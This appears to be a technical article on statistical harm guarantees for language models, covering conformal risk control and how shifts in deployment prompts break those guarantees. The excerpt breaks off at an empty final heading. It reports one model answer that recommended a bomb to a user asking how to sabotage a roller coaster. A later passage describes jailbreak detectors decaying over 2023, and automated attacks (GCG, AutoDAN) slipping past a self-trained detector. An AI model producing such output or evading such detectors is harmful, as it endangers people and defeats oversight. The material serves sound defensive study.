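# Distribution shift between calibration prompts and deployment prompts in harm risk control

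## What a harm guarantee promises and why it needs exchangeable prompts

Harm risk control uses statistics to limit how often, or how badly, a language model's responses cause harm. Before deploying a model, an operator collects a sample of prompts (the inputs that users send), lets the model answer them, scores each answer for harm, and then sets some adjustable part of the system so that harm stays below a chosen limit. The methods grew out of conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. They make no assumption about how the model works, but they do assume that prompts arriving after deployment behave like further draws from the source of the sample. When this assumption fails, the failure is called distribution shift.

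The loss is the harm score of one response, between 0 (harmless) and 1. It may come from human raters or from an automatic scorer such as Detoxify, a machine-learning model that rates the toxicity of text. The calibration prompts are the n prompts whose responses the operator scored before deployment. The adjustable part is usually a refusal threshold or the system prompt, the operator's standing instruction to the model.

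*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a refusal threshold. The model generates several candidate responses to each prompt, an automatic scorer rates them, and the system keeps only the candidates that score below a threshold t. If none remain, the model declines to answer, which counts as zero loss. For the calibration prompts, human raters also score the candidates, and a prompt's loss at threshold t is the worst human rating among the candidates kept. The guarantee concerns the human ratings, so it holds even if the automatic scorer disagrees with them, but disagreement makes the system less useful because the threshold has to be stricter. Raising t can only let more candidates through, so the loss never falls as t rises, which the proof below requires. Since an operator can meet any limit by refusing everything, the sensible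 aim is the most permissive threshold that still meets the limit.

### Loss, risk and the tail

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss, which belongs to a single response, from the risk, which summarises the loss over a whole distribution of prompts. The choice of summary matters. If the whole distribution consists of ten responses with losses 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.90, the mean risk is 0.14. Value at risk (VaR) at level β is the loss that a share β of responses does not exceed; at β = 0.8 it is the eighth-smallest loss, 0.10. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level β is the average loss over the worst share 1 − β of responses; at β = 0.8 it is the mean of 0.30 and 0.90, which is 0.60. If the worst loss falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the mean drops to 0.08 and CVaR to 0.30, but VaR stays at 0.10 because it does not depend on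 how large the losses above its cut-off are.

All three are weighted averages of quantiles. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, write F⁻¹(p) for the smallest loss that at least a share p of responses does not exceed, and define

R = ∫₀¹ ψ(p) F⁻¹(p) dp,

where the weights ψ(p) are non-negative and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean. Putting all the weight at p = β gives VaR, and a weight of 1/(1 − β) above β with zero below it gives CVaR. It follows that anyone who can bound the whole quantile function from above has bounded every risk of this kind at once.

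Chen and colleagues argue for CVaR. Most responses from a modern model are harmless, so the rare bad ones barely change the mean, and VaR understates the tail for the reason given above. However, CVaR is harder to estimate. With 200 calibration prompts and β = 0.8, the estimate depends on the 40 worst losses, and the few largest of these strongly affect it.

### Two forms of guarantee

Conformal risk control limits the expected loss on the next prompt. Let L_i(t) be the loss of calibration prompt i at threshold t, and let α be the limit on the risk. The rule of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, picks the largest t for which

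(L₁(t) + … + L_n(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

(Their own parameter runs the other way, growing with caution, so that they pick the smallest value.) The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the unknown loss of the next prompt, taken at its worst. With 99 calibration prompts and α = 0.05, the calibration losses may sum to at most 4, an average of about 0.040. With fewer than 19 prompts no threshold qualifies, even if every response is harmless, and the system refuses everything. Writing t̂ for the chosen threshold, the theorem is

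E[L_{n+1}(t̂)] ≤ α.

The expectation is over the calibration prompts and the next prompt together, so α limits the average risk across all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, and the risk with one particular set can exceed α. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on tumour images, with the share of missed tumour pixels as the loss, α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the risk on held-out images averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114, so many individual splits must have exceeded 0.1. This matters for a deployed chatbot because the same threshold applies to every later prompt, so the effect of an unlucky calibration set persists.

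The other form of guarantee addresses exactly that. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, require

P(R(t̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R(t̂) is the true risk of the chosen setting and the probability runs over the calibration draw alone. Here δ is the allowed probability that an unlucky calibration sample yields a false guarantee. The procedure takes a finite list of N candidate settings and starts from the hypothesis, for each one, that its risk exceeds α. From the calibration losses it computes a p-value, a number that is unlikely to be small if the hypothesis is true. It then keeps the candidates whose p-value is at most δ/N. Dividing δ by N (the Bonferroni correction) holds the chance of even one wrong acceptance to δ, so the operator may afterwards pick any surviving candidate for any reason, including its helpfulness on the same data.

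Hoeffding's inequality bounds the mean risk above by the average calibration loss plus a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 3,500 prompts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.021. Correcting for 20 candidates by splitting δ among them raises it only to 0.029.

*Learn then Test* also works when the candidates have no order. Refusal thresholds can be ordered from strict to lax, but system prompts can't, because one wording may be safer on medical questions and worse on insults. The conformal rule above fails in such cases. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that if the loss can both rise and fall as the parameter increases, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to its maximum, even when the data are exchangeable.

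For the mean risk, each of the two forms implies a weaker version of the other. If the risk is at most α except with probability δ, then the expected loss is at most α + δ, because the loss cannot exceed 1. The reverse implication is much weaker. An expected loss of at most 0.05 implies only that the mean risk reaches 0.5 for no more than one calibration set in ten. The results of the tumour experiment were far tighter than this worst case, but the theorem alone does not exclude it.

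### A guarantee for a chatbot

Zollo and colleagues applied the second form to a chatbot. They wrote 20 candidate system prompts and sampled 3,500 calibration prompts from the varied user queries in Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset. Flan-T5-XXL, an 11.3-billion-parameter model from 2022, produced the responses, and Detoxify scored their toxicity. The model is now of historical interest only, but the statistics don't depend on it. The target was a VaR at β = 0.925 of at most α = 0.05, with δ = 0.05. This means that, with probability at least 95% over the draw of calibration prompts, at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score no higher than 0.05.

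In a sample of 3,500 responses, the 7.5% limit is about 262 responses. A system prompt with 262 responses above 0.05 is right at that limit, so it can't be certified with any confidence. A plain binomial test at δ = 0.05 would pass a single candidate with at most about 236 such responses, or about 219 if δ is split among 20 candidates. Zollo and colleagues used a Berk–Jones bound, which limits all quantiles together and so has to be somewhat stricter at any single one.

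They then compared two ways of choosing a system prompt. The system prompt with the highest average helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, exceeded the toxicity limit on held-out prompts. The most helpful system prompt among those with an acceptable bound stayed within the limit. Their wording was similar, with the first asking for accurate information, wisdom and friendliness, and the second for positivity, shared knowledge and kindness. Under the first, the response at the 92.5% quantile of the test losses recommended a bomb to a user who had asked how to sabotage a roller coaster. The model refused the same request under the second. An operator would hardly have predicted this difference from reading the two instructions, which is a fair argument for measuring the harm that each system prompt allows.

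Even if the users never change, the guarantee is narrower than the word suggests. It remains true if 75,000 of a million responses exceed a toxicity of 0.05, by any amount. Zollo and colleagues point out that it protects no particular individual and is only as good as the loss function, which in their case is a Detoxify score. They also assume that the model behind the interface stays the same and that its temperature, the setting for randomness in its output, matches the one used in calibration.

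### The rank argument

Both forms of guarantee extend results from scored prompts to unscored ones. The conformal form relies on exchangeability to do this. A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if its joint distribution is the same in every order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) lists two common ways to obtain exchangeability, which are drawing independently from one distribution and sampling without replacement from a fixed pool. If an operator shuffles a log of old prompts, scores the first n and sets the rest aside, the shuffle alone makes all of them exchangeable, whatever the log contains.

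For a fixed threshold, consider the n calibration losses together with the loss of the next prompt, where we assume for simplicity that no two are equal. Exchangeability makes every ordering of these n + 1 losses equally likely, so the next loss has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking any given rank. With 99 calibration losses, the next loss exceeds the 95th smallest of them only if it is one of the five largest of all 100 losses, which happens with probability exactly 5%. This result doesn't depend on the model or the shape of the loss distribution, and it is exact for 99 prompts rather than a large-sample approximation.

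The proof of conformal risk control applies the same idea to averages. Imagine that the operator could see the next prompt's losses too, and chose the largest threshold t′ at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. Put the n + 1 loss curves, one per prompt, into a bag and forget their order. The threshold t′ depends only on what is in the bag. Given the bag, exchangeability makes the next prompt's curve a uniform draw from it, so

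E[L_{n+1}(t′) | bag] = (L₁(t′) + … + L_{n+1}(t′)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The real operator cannot see the next curve and uses a loss of 1 in its place. This makes the chosen threshold t̂ at least as strict as t′, so t̂ ≤ t′. Losses never fall as the threshold loosens, so L_{n+1}(t̂) ≤ L_{n+1}(t′). Averaging over all possible bags gives the theorem.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits this proof into two separate parts. The first shows that monotone losses make the algorithm stable, meaning here that leaving out one data point never moves the threshold in the unsafe direction. The second shows that stability yields risk control. The first part holds for any dataset, so any assumption about where prompts come from enters in the second, at the equals sign in the display above.

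That equality fails when the next prompt comes from a different distribution. The threshold t′ still exists, the average over the bag is still at most α, and t̂ is still the stricter of the two thresholds. But the next prompt's curve is no longer equally likely to be any member of the bag, so the conditional expectation becomes a weighted average whose weights the operator does not know. Without further information, the operator can bound it only by the largest loss in the bag, which may well be 1.

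Suppose that at the chosen threshold, 4 of the 99 calibration prompts, all about poisons, have loss 1 and the other 95 have loss 0. If the next prompt comes from the same source, its expected loss is at most 0.05. But if a new group of users arrives and asks only about poisons, the expected loss is close to 1. The calibration scores and the threshold are the same in both cases, so checking the calibration data would not reveal the difference.

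### Why the quantile bounds ask for more

Exchangeability alone is too weak for guarantees that hold with probability 1 − δ, because these are claims about the distribution the prompts come from. If we draw one prompt at random and repeat it n + 1 times, the sequence is exchangeable, and the conformal guarantee holds because the next loss equals the ones already scored. But we learn almost nothing about the distribution from n copies of one prompt. *Learn then Test* and the quantile bounds therefore assume independent draws from that distribution.

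Snell and colleagues use the independence of the calibration losses to bound the loss distribution F. If F is continuous, the values F(X) for independent losses X behave like independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, whatever F is. Statisticians know how the ordered values of such draws are distributed, so one can compute numbers b₁ ≤ … ≤ b_n such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the population with losses at or below the i-th smallest calibration loss is at least b_i, for all i together. This gives a lower bound on F and hence an upper bound on every quantile, from which bounds on the mean, VaR and CVaR follow. If deployment prompts produce a different loss distribution, these bounds still hold for the calibration distribution but may not hold for the new one.

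These bounds are safe but loose, and later work has tried to tighten them. Chen and colleagues replace the bound on the whole distribution with a normal approximation for the one risk of interest. Their theorem holds only as the number of calibration prompts grows to infinity, although they mention finite-sample guarantees in their introduction. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, using image and emotion-recognition tasks with missed labels as the loss. With 200 calibration points, a CVaR limit at β = 0.8 and a required confidence of 90%, the method of Chen and colleagues kept the risk within the limit in about 84% of trials. The bounds of Snell and colleagues did so in every trial, but they held the risk far below the limit, which in a chatbot would mean needless refusals.

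The method that Shi and colleagues propose extends the rank argument, and it kept to the limit in 92 to 96% of trials. The n calibration losses divide the scale from 0 to 1 into n + 1 bins. When m more prompts arrive, every way of distributing their losses over the bins has the same probability, m! n!/(m + n)!. With two calibration prompts and two new ones, there are six arrangements, each with probability 1/6, and in one of them both new losses are higher than both calibration losses. Counting arrangements this way gives a bound on the CVaR of the next m responses that is valid for small samples. It also gives CVaR the averaged kind of guarantee, which *Conformal Risk Control* had achieved for VaR but left open for CVaR.

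The newer method still assumes that calibration and test losses are drawn independently from a single distribution, and Shi and colleagues name distribution shift as the limitation of their work. Zollo and colleagues call the same requirement foundational and address one violation of it, covariate shift, in which the distribution of prompts changes but the loss for a given prompt does not. In their chatbot experiment without shift, the calibration and held-out prompts came from the same dataset, so the requirement was met by design. An operator cannot ensure this for deployment prompts, which users have not yet written.

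## How deployment prompts come to differ from calibration prompts

A calibration record has two parts, the prompt x and the loss ℓ of the response. The loss is random even for a fixed prompt, because a language model samples its words, so the probability of a record is a product:

p(x, ℓ) = p(x) · p(ℓ | x).

Here p(x) is the frequency of prompt x, and p(ℓ | x) is the distribution of the loss for that prompt. P is the distribution of calibration prompts, and Q is the distribution of deployment prompts. Under covariate shift, only p(x) changes, so deployment records follow q(x) · p(ℓ | x). The new users who ask only about poisons are an example, because the model treats each poison question as it did before. If p(ℓ | x) changes instead, the same questions keep arriving, but the model answers them differently or the scorer rates the answers differently.

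Under covariate shift, each calibration score is still correct for its prompt, but the prompts appear in different proportions in deployment. If the loss for a given prompt changes, the scores themselves are out of date, and reweighting them won't help.

The two changes also differ in how easily an operator can notice them. A deployment log contains prompts but usually no harm scores. With enough prompts, the operator can compare topics or train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. If the classifier beats chance on prompts it has not seen, P and Q differ. Suppose instead that the prompts stay the same but an update makes the model answer poison questions it used to refuse. The prompts have the same distribution with or without the update, so an alarm computed from prompts alone goes off equally often in both cases. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it detects the update 5% of the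 time. The responses may contain a hint, such as fewer refusals, but someone has to score them to learn whether harm has increased.

Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends partly on how finely the operator describes prompts. Suppose the operator records only whether a prompt is ordinary or hostile, and a new jailbreak (a text that gets a model past its safety training) starts to circulate and works better than the old ones. The loss for any exact wording stays the same, but the harm rate of the hostile group rises, so the loss given the description has changed. Describing prompts by their full text makes covariate shift a more credible assumption. However, hardly any deployment prompt then matches a calibration prompt, so the operator needs some way to decide which prompts are similar.

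### New users and new topics

Timestamped chat logs show how quickly the mix of prompts can change. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied English-language conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day and classified them by the user's purpose with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. More complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. In a calibration sample from early April, writing requests would have been only about half as common as they were in late September.

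Most of this change came from new users, who behaved differently from the start, while existing users largely kept their habits. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 individual users and compared the first and last quarters of each person's active days. Message complexity and task completion changed about three times as much across the population as they did within individuals. An operator who checks for shift only among existing customers would therefore miss most of it. But both samples exclude anyone who had used the service in the first three months of 2024, so Copilot's full traffic, which includes those older users, may have changed more slowly.

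The user population can also change over time. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers the period from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Early users were disproportionately male, but the gap later narrowed sharply, and adoption grew faster in lower-income countries.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, quantified such differences in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI models in return for sharing what they wrote. Their metric, MAUVE, converts prompts to vectors, clusters the vectors and compares how often each cluster occurs in two samples. A score near 1 means that the samples look alike, and a score near 0 means that they hardly overlap. Random splits of the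 English prompts scored 0.96. Prompts from earlier months compared with 1,000 prompts from a later month scored 0.54 on average, and the score fell as the gap grew. Groups of users who differed in when they joined and how much they wrote scored 0.61. Regions such as California and Tokyo scored only 0.05. Language may explain part of the regional gap, because Seegmiller and Preum meant to keep only English prompts but print an example from Paris that is in French.

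A similarity score is a poor guide to how much the loss will change. In the same study, Seegmiller and Preum trained models on prompts from one period, group or region and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model's responses with those of a model whose training data included the test period, group or region, and GPT-4o judged which response was better. On later months, the models with older training data lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Models tested on a different user group lost 88% and won 2%, even though MAUVE rated the shift between groups as milder than the shift over time. The comparison between the two tests is not entirely fair, because the competing training sets overlapped in the test over time but came from separate groups in the other. GPT-4o also judged quality rather than harm.

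If an operator has no logs yet and calibrates on public prompts, the mismatch exists from the first day. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot and found that creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations among WildChat's occasional users, against 3.5% among Copilot's. The figures were 14.5% and 5.1% for programming, and 0.6% and 3.2% for travel. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. WildChat's later months also contain large bursts of automated requests that repeat a single template, so Hicke and Tomlinson dropped the data from September 2024 onwards.

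Topics also change, and in different directions on different services. Complex research became more common on Copilot, but in WildChat it fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of conversations between March 2023 and August 2024, while text generation rose from 22.8% to 55.3%. An operator therefore can't safely use drift on another service to forecast drift on its own. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analyses the Australian conversations in WildChat, reports that use broadened from practical tasks towards conversational, reflective and personal subjects. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar trend within individuals. Its participants brought a steadily wider range of topics to ChatGPT, with a marked rise after GPT-4o's release, and used it more for health and mental health.

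This last result conflicts with the Copilot data, in which the number of different purposes and subjects per user fell by roughly 10 to 30% over time. The difference may arise because Copilot was attached to a search engine while ChatGPT is a general assistant, but neither study tests this. None of these studies measured harm, but they do show growth in subjects such as mental health, where a careless answer can hurt someone. Even a few percentage points of such growth can matter for a limit on the tail of the harm distribution.

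### A small group of prompts and a tail limit

Suppose that an operator calibrates on 1,000 prompts, of which 980 are ordinary and 20 are hostile, meaning that the user is trying to obtain harmful material. The model responds harmfully to 0.2% of ordinary prompts and 10% of hostile ones. Harmful responses have loss 1 and all others have loss 0. The operator requires a VaR at β = 0.99 of at most 0.5, which amounts to allowing no more than 1% of responses to be harmful. The expected harmful share is

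0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 0.004,

or about four responses in 1,000. A plain binomial test at δ = 0.05 accepts up to four, so a typical calibration sample would pass.

After deployment, the hostile share rises to 20%. The two harm rates stay the same, so this is purely a covariate shift, and the harmful share becomes

0.80 × 0.002 + 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 0.022.

More than 1% of responses are now harmful, and VaR at 0.99 is 1, twice the limit. The table shows what happens in between.

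| Hostile share of prompts | Harmful share (mean loss) | VaR at 0.99 | CVaR at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 8% | 0.98% | 0 | 0.98 |
| 9% | 1.08% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 2.16% | 1 | 1 |

VaR stays at 0 while the hostile share rises from 2% to 8%, then jumps to 1 at about 8.2%, so tracking VaR alone would have given no warning. The mean rises steadily but would still be within a limit of 0.05 at the end. CVaR at 0.99 equals the harmful share divided by 0.01 until it reaches 1, so it rises a hundred times as fast as the mean. It would exceed a limit of 0.5 once the hostile share passed about 3.1%.

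With graded losses the jump becomes a slope, which can still be steep. Let s be the hostile share, and let F_o(v) and F_h(v) be the shares of ordinary and hostile prompts whose loss is at most v. VaR is the v that solves (1 − s)F_o(v) + sF_h(v) = β. Differentiating with respect to s gives

dv/ds = (F_o(v) − F_h(v)) / f(v),

where f(v) is the density of losses near v in the mixture. The fewer responses have a loss near the current VaR, the faster VaR moves. If a model either refuses outright or complies fully, few responses have middling losses, and VaR crosses that range quickly.

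The example assumes the harm rates are known, but an operator can only estimate them. Two harmful responses to 20 hostile prompts give an exact 95% interval of 1.2% to 31.7% for the true rate. Even if the ordinary rate were known exactly, the harmful share after the shift could be anywhere from 0.4% to 6.5%. Counting each hostile prompt about twelve times would correct the mix of prompts but would not narrow this range.

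An experiment with real models shows a similar failure under a much milder shift. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, let models answer multiple-choice science questions only when an uncertainty score was below a threshold. The limit was a 10% error rate among answered questions, with δ = 0.05. They calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. The error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Qwen3-4B's average error rate across all trials was still within the limit, at 9.9%.

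In that study, a question counted as hard if the model itself was uncertain about it, so this definition might have guaranteed the failure. But when Salem and colleagues used a different model's uncertainty instead, 31 to 39% of trials still exceeded the limit. Even without a shift, 9 to 11% of trials exceeded it, although δ allows only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this excess to the small calibration set. A valid confidence bound already accounts for small samples, so more plausible causes are noise in the test samples and choosing among 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple comparisons.

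### Jailbreaks over ten months of 2023

Hostile prompts change in wording as well as in number. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. They included only manually written jailbreaks that work in a single message and can be combined with any harmful request. The benign prompts came from WildChat.

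About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts derive from 76 texts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. Votes don't measure how often people used a text, so Piet and colleagues simulated its use by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the time, on average, they drew in proportion to total votes, as a novice looking for a popular jailbreak might. Otherwise they drew in proportion to the recent gain in votes, as an experienced user following trends might. Another 900 prompts came from online forums and were checked manually. The timing of roughly three-quarters of the attacks therefore depends on a guess about how votes relate to use.

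Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of labelled prompts to detect jailbreaks, then left it unchanged. They set its sensitivity so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign prompts. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

This could affect a harm guarantee. Suppose an operator places such a detector in front of the model and calibrates in the first month. Jailbreaks stay at 20% of incoming prompts, but the jailbreaks that get past the detector rise from 0.04% of incoming prompts to 1.1% nine months later. The model then faces about 27 times as many attacks as it did at first.

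Weekly self-training removed most of this decline. Each week, Piet and colleagues used the current detector to label the new prompts, then trained the next detector on the accumulated data as if those labels were correct. Over the whole period, at the same false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and the self-trained one caught 99.7%. A detector retrained each week on human labels also caught 99.7%.

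The method depends on an accurate first detector and on jailbreaks changing slowly, because when a detector mislabels new jailbreaks, the next detector is trained on the mistakes. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the fixed detector caught 98.0%. With human labels, the retrained detector would have caught 99.8%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training did help, catching 97.3% of jailbreaks compared with 95.5% for the fixed detector, but self-training every two months brought no gain.

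The self-trained detector missed most attacks when the change was sudden. Piet and colleagues tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods that search for text that breaks a model's safety training. It flagged 14% of the GCG attacks that produced a harmful response and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. A second method, active monitoring, flagged 79% and 51%. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the request attached to it, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the responses. New wording matters less to this method because it tests what a text does. But it was less accurate than the self-trained detector on ordinary jailbreaks, missing 4.1% of those that produced harm at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

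Two assumptions limit what can be concluded from the 5.5% figure. Piet and colleagues assume that whether a given prompt is malicious never changes, so their data contain covariate shift by design. They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The rise therefore shows how a detector's performance declines as particular jailbreaks become more or less common. An attacker who adapts to the detector could make it fail much faster. The data are also from 2023, so the rates may not apply to current jailbreaks.

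### When the same prompt brings a different loss

The operator can change the loss for a given prompt by editing the system prompt, even if the users stay the same. The same user prompt can get a harmful answer under one system prompt and a refusal under another, as with the roller-coaster question. An edit after calibration can therefore invalidate the scores even when the logged user prompts look no different.

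Salem and colleagues measured the effect of changing the prompt template, the fixed text around each question. They calibrated Qwen3-4B with a standard template and kept the same threshold when they switched to others. With a formal academic template, the error rate among answered questions was 0.078, below the limit of 0.10. With a template that asked the model to reason step by step, it was 0.203, about twice the limit. Recalibrating on questions in the reasoning template lowered the error rate to 0.067, but the share of questions answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

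Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to higher uncertainty scores under the reasoning template, even for correct answers. Higher scores would explain why the model answered fewer questions than with the standard template (67.4% against 86.9%), but not why so many of the remaining answers were wrong. For that to happen, answers with the same score must have been more likely to be wrong under the reasoning template. The result comes from one small model on one benchmark, and the loss measures wrong answers, not harm. The formal template shows that some edits make little difference, though an operator would have to score new responses to find out which.

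A template edit counts as a covariate shift if we treat the template as part of the prompt. But no calibration prompt contains the new template, so reweighting the old scores cannot correct for the shift. However we describe the edit, the operator knows when it happens and needs new scores afterward. Salem and colleagues suggest that a few hundred are enough.

Model updates are harder to notice when another company supplies the model. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar change of model in fact-checking. Their system splits a response into separate claims, scores each one, and removes those below a threshold, so that with a chosen probability every remaining claim is true. They filtered Qwen3-4B's responses twice, once with a threshold calibrated on its own claims and once with a threshold calibrated on GPT-4's claims.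 With the GPT-4 threshold, the share of fully correct responses could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics problems. Some scorers still met the target by discarding many true claims, but they didn't meet it consistently with other models.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of changing the model. The GPT-4 calibration set was 50 human-annotated claims from an earlier study, while the matching set came from 50 of the test queries, so the two may also have differed in subject and in how their claims were labelled. An update from one version of a model to the next may also be a smaller change than the switch from GPT-4 to Qwen3-4B. Still, the result is a good reason for operators to rescore the calibration prompts after an update.

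### Harm scorers on unfamiliar prompts

When an automatic scorer in harm risk control only filters responses, as with the refusal threshold, the guarantee allows for its mistakes as long as they are no more common after deployment. Mistakes did become more common in factuality experiments when Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test responses with plausible falsehoods written by a language model. The scorers often failed to tell these from true claims, and factuality fell well below the target.

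Adding false claims to the calibration data helped only if there were enough of them. With 25% in the test data and 10% in calibration, factuality was still far below the target. With 25% in both, it reached the target, but the stricter threshold left many more responses empty by removing every claim. The equivalent in harm control would be a system that meets its limit by refusing much more often.

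In the second role, the scorer's output is itself the loss, as with Detoxify in the chatbot experiment. The guarantee then covers scores, so true harm can rise while the measured risk stays the same if the scorer becomes less accurate on new prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson found a harmless version of this problem when they asked GPT-4o-mini whether each conversation had completed the user's task. A check on WildChat showed that many conversations it marked incomplete contained no real task, such as those where the user wrote only "Hi". A change in the share of such messages would change the measured completion rate even if the chatbot performed just as well. Hicke and Tomlinson decided to treat the score as a measure of how concrete the task was.

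The detectors tested by Piet and colleagues offer indirect evidence about safety. PromptGuard, a ready-made jailbreak detector from Meta, missed 13.1% of their jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector trained on the first month of the same data missed 2.0%. Part of the gap is probably due to size, since PromptGuard has 86 million parameters and the other detector has three billion. The results for GCG and AutoDAN are stronger evidence because they concern a single detector, which caught over 99% of familiar attacks but at most 14% of the harmful unfamiliar ones. However, these detectors classify prompts, while a harm scorer rates responses. A harmful response may be easy to recognise even when the prompt is strange, so harm scorers may not fail as badly.

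The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of their calibration labels at random, the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered fell from 85% to 57%, and the error limit held in every trial. Most answers had been right, so most flips turned a right answer into an apparent mistake, and the threshold became stricter. Similarly, random errors in harm scores would mostly make harmless responses look harmful, which would reduce helpfulness but not safety. On unfamiliar attacks, however, the scorer may rate harmful responses as harmless.

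In the running example, 2.16% of responses are harmful after the shift. If the scorer rates more than about 54% of these as harmless and raises no false alarms, the measured share falls below 1%. The measured VaR at 0.99 is then 0, as it was in calibration, although the true value is 1. Scoring more deployment responses with the same scorer would not correct this, so the operator would need people to check a sample of the responses the scorer rated harmless.

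## Correcting for a known shift by reweighting calibration prompts

An operator who knows how the mix of prompts has changed can correct for covariate shift by counting some calibration prompts more than others. The right count is the density ratio,

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

which is how much more likely prompt x is under the deployment distribution Q than under the calibration distribution P. In the running example, hostile prompts rise from 2% to 20% of traffic, so each has a ratio of 0.20/0.02 = 10. Ordinary prompts fall from 98% to 80%, and their ratio is 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82.

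Statisticians have long used such ratios to correct averages. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses them to make the rank argument valid under a known shift, and the resulting guarantee holds for small samples as well as large ones.

### From equal ranks to weighted ranks

In the rank argument, exchangeability makes the next prompt equally likely to be any member of the bag. The smallest case shows what replaces this under covariate shift. Suppose the bag holds two records, prompt a with loss ℓ_a and prompt b with loss ℓ_b, and we have forgotten which came from calibration and which from deployment. If a is the deployment prompt, the probability of the two records is

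p(b) p(ℓ_b | b) · q(a) p(ℓ_a | a).

If b is the deployment prompt, it is

p(a) p(ℓ_a | a) · q(b) p(ℓ_b | b).

Both products contain the same two loss terms, which cancel when we compare them. They cancel only because the loss for a given prompt has the same distribution before and after deployment. Dividing what remains by p(a)p(b) gives

P(a is the deployment prompt | bag) = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)).

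If a is hostile and b is ordinary, this probability is 10/10.82, or about 92%, whereas exchangeability would make it 50%.

With n calibration prompts the calculation is the same, because whichever record we assign to deployment contributes a q where the others contribute a p. Write x for the next prompt and W for the total w(x₁) + … + w(x_n) + w(x). Given the bag, the next loss is the i-th calibration loss with probability

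π_i = w(x_i) / W,

and it is the one new member with probability π_{n+1} = w(x) / W. The new loss is unknown, so the method places its share π_{n+1} at the worst possible value. For harm scores that is 1. Tibshirani and colleagues put it at infinity, because they were predicting quantities with no upper limit.

The weighted quantile U_β(x) is the smallest value such that the losses at or below it carry a total share of at least β. The theorem is

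P(L_{n+1} ≤ U_β(x)) ≥ β,

where the probability covers the draw of the calibration prompts and of the next prompt together. If every ratio is 1, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the ordinary conformal result returns.

### What the theorem assumes

The operator must know w up to a constant factor, which cancels from the shares. The distribution of the loss for a given prompt must be the same in calibration and deployment. Q must also put no mass where P has none. For example, if an operator calibrates only on English prompts and a tenth of the deployment prompts are in Tamil, no weighting of the calibration prompts can represent the Tamil ones.

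Reweighting can also make the bound less precise. When no two losses are equal, ordinary conformal prediction exceeds its target probability by at most 1/(n + 1). Tibshirani and colleagues point out that this limit does not hold with weights, because a single prompt can carry a large share of the total weight. The weighted bound is then still valid, but it may be far too cautious.

Their experiment used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five variables each. They built 90% prediction intervals and resampled the test data so that two of the variables shifted by a known amount. Over 5,000 trials, unweighted intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time on average. Weighting with the true ratios raised this to 90.8%, and ratios estimated from the data gave 91.0%. Reweighting is easier with five numerical variables and a smooth shift than with text, so the experiment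 is better evidence for the theory than for any particular use on prompts.

### Weighted conformal risk control

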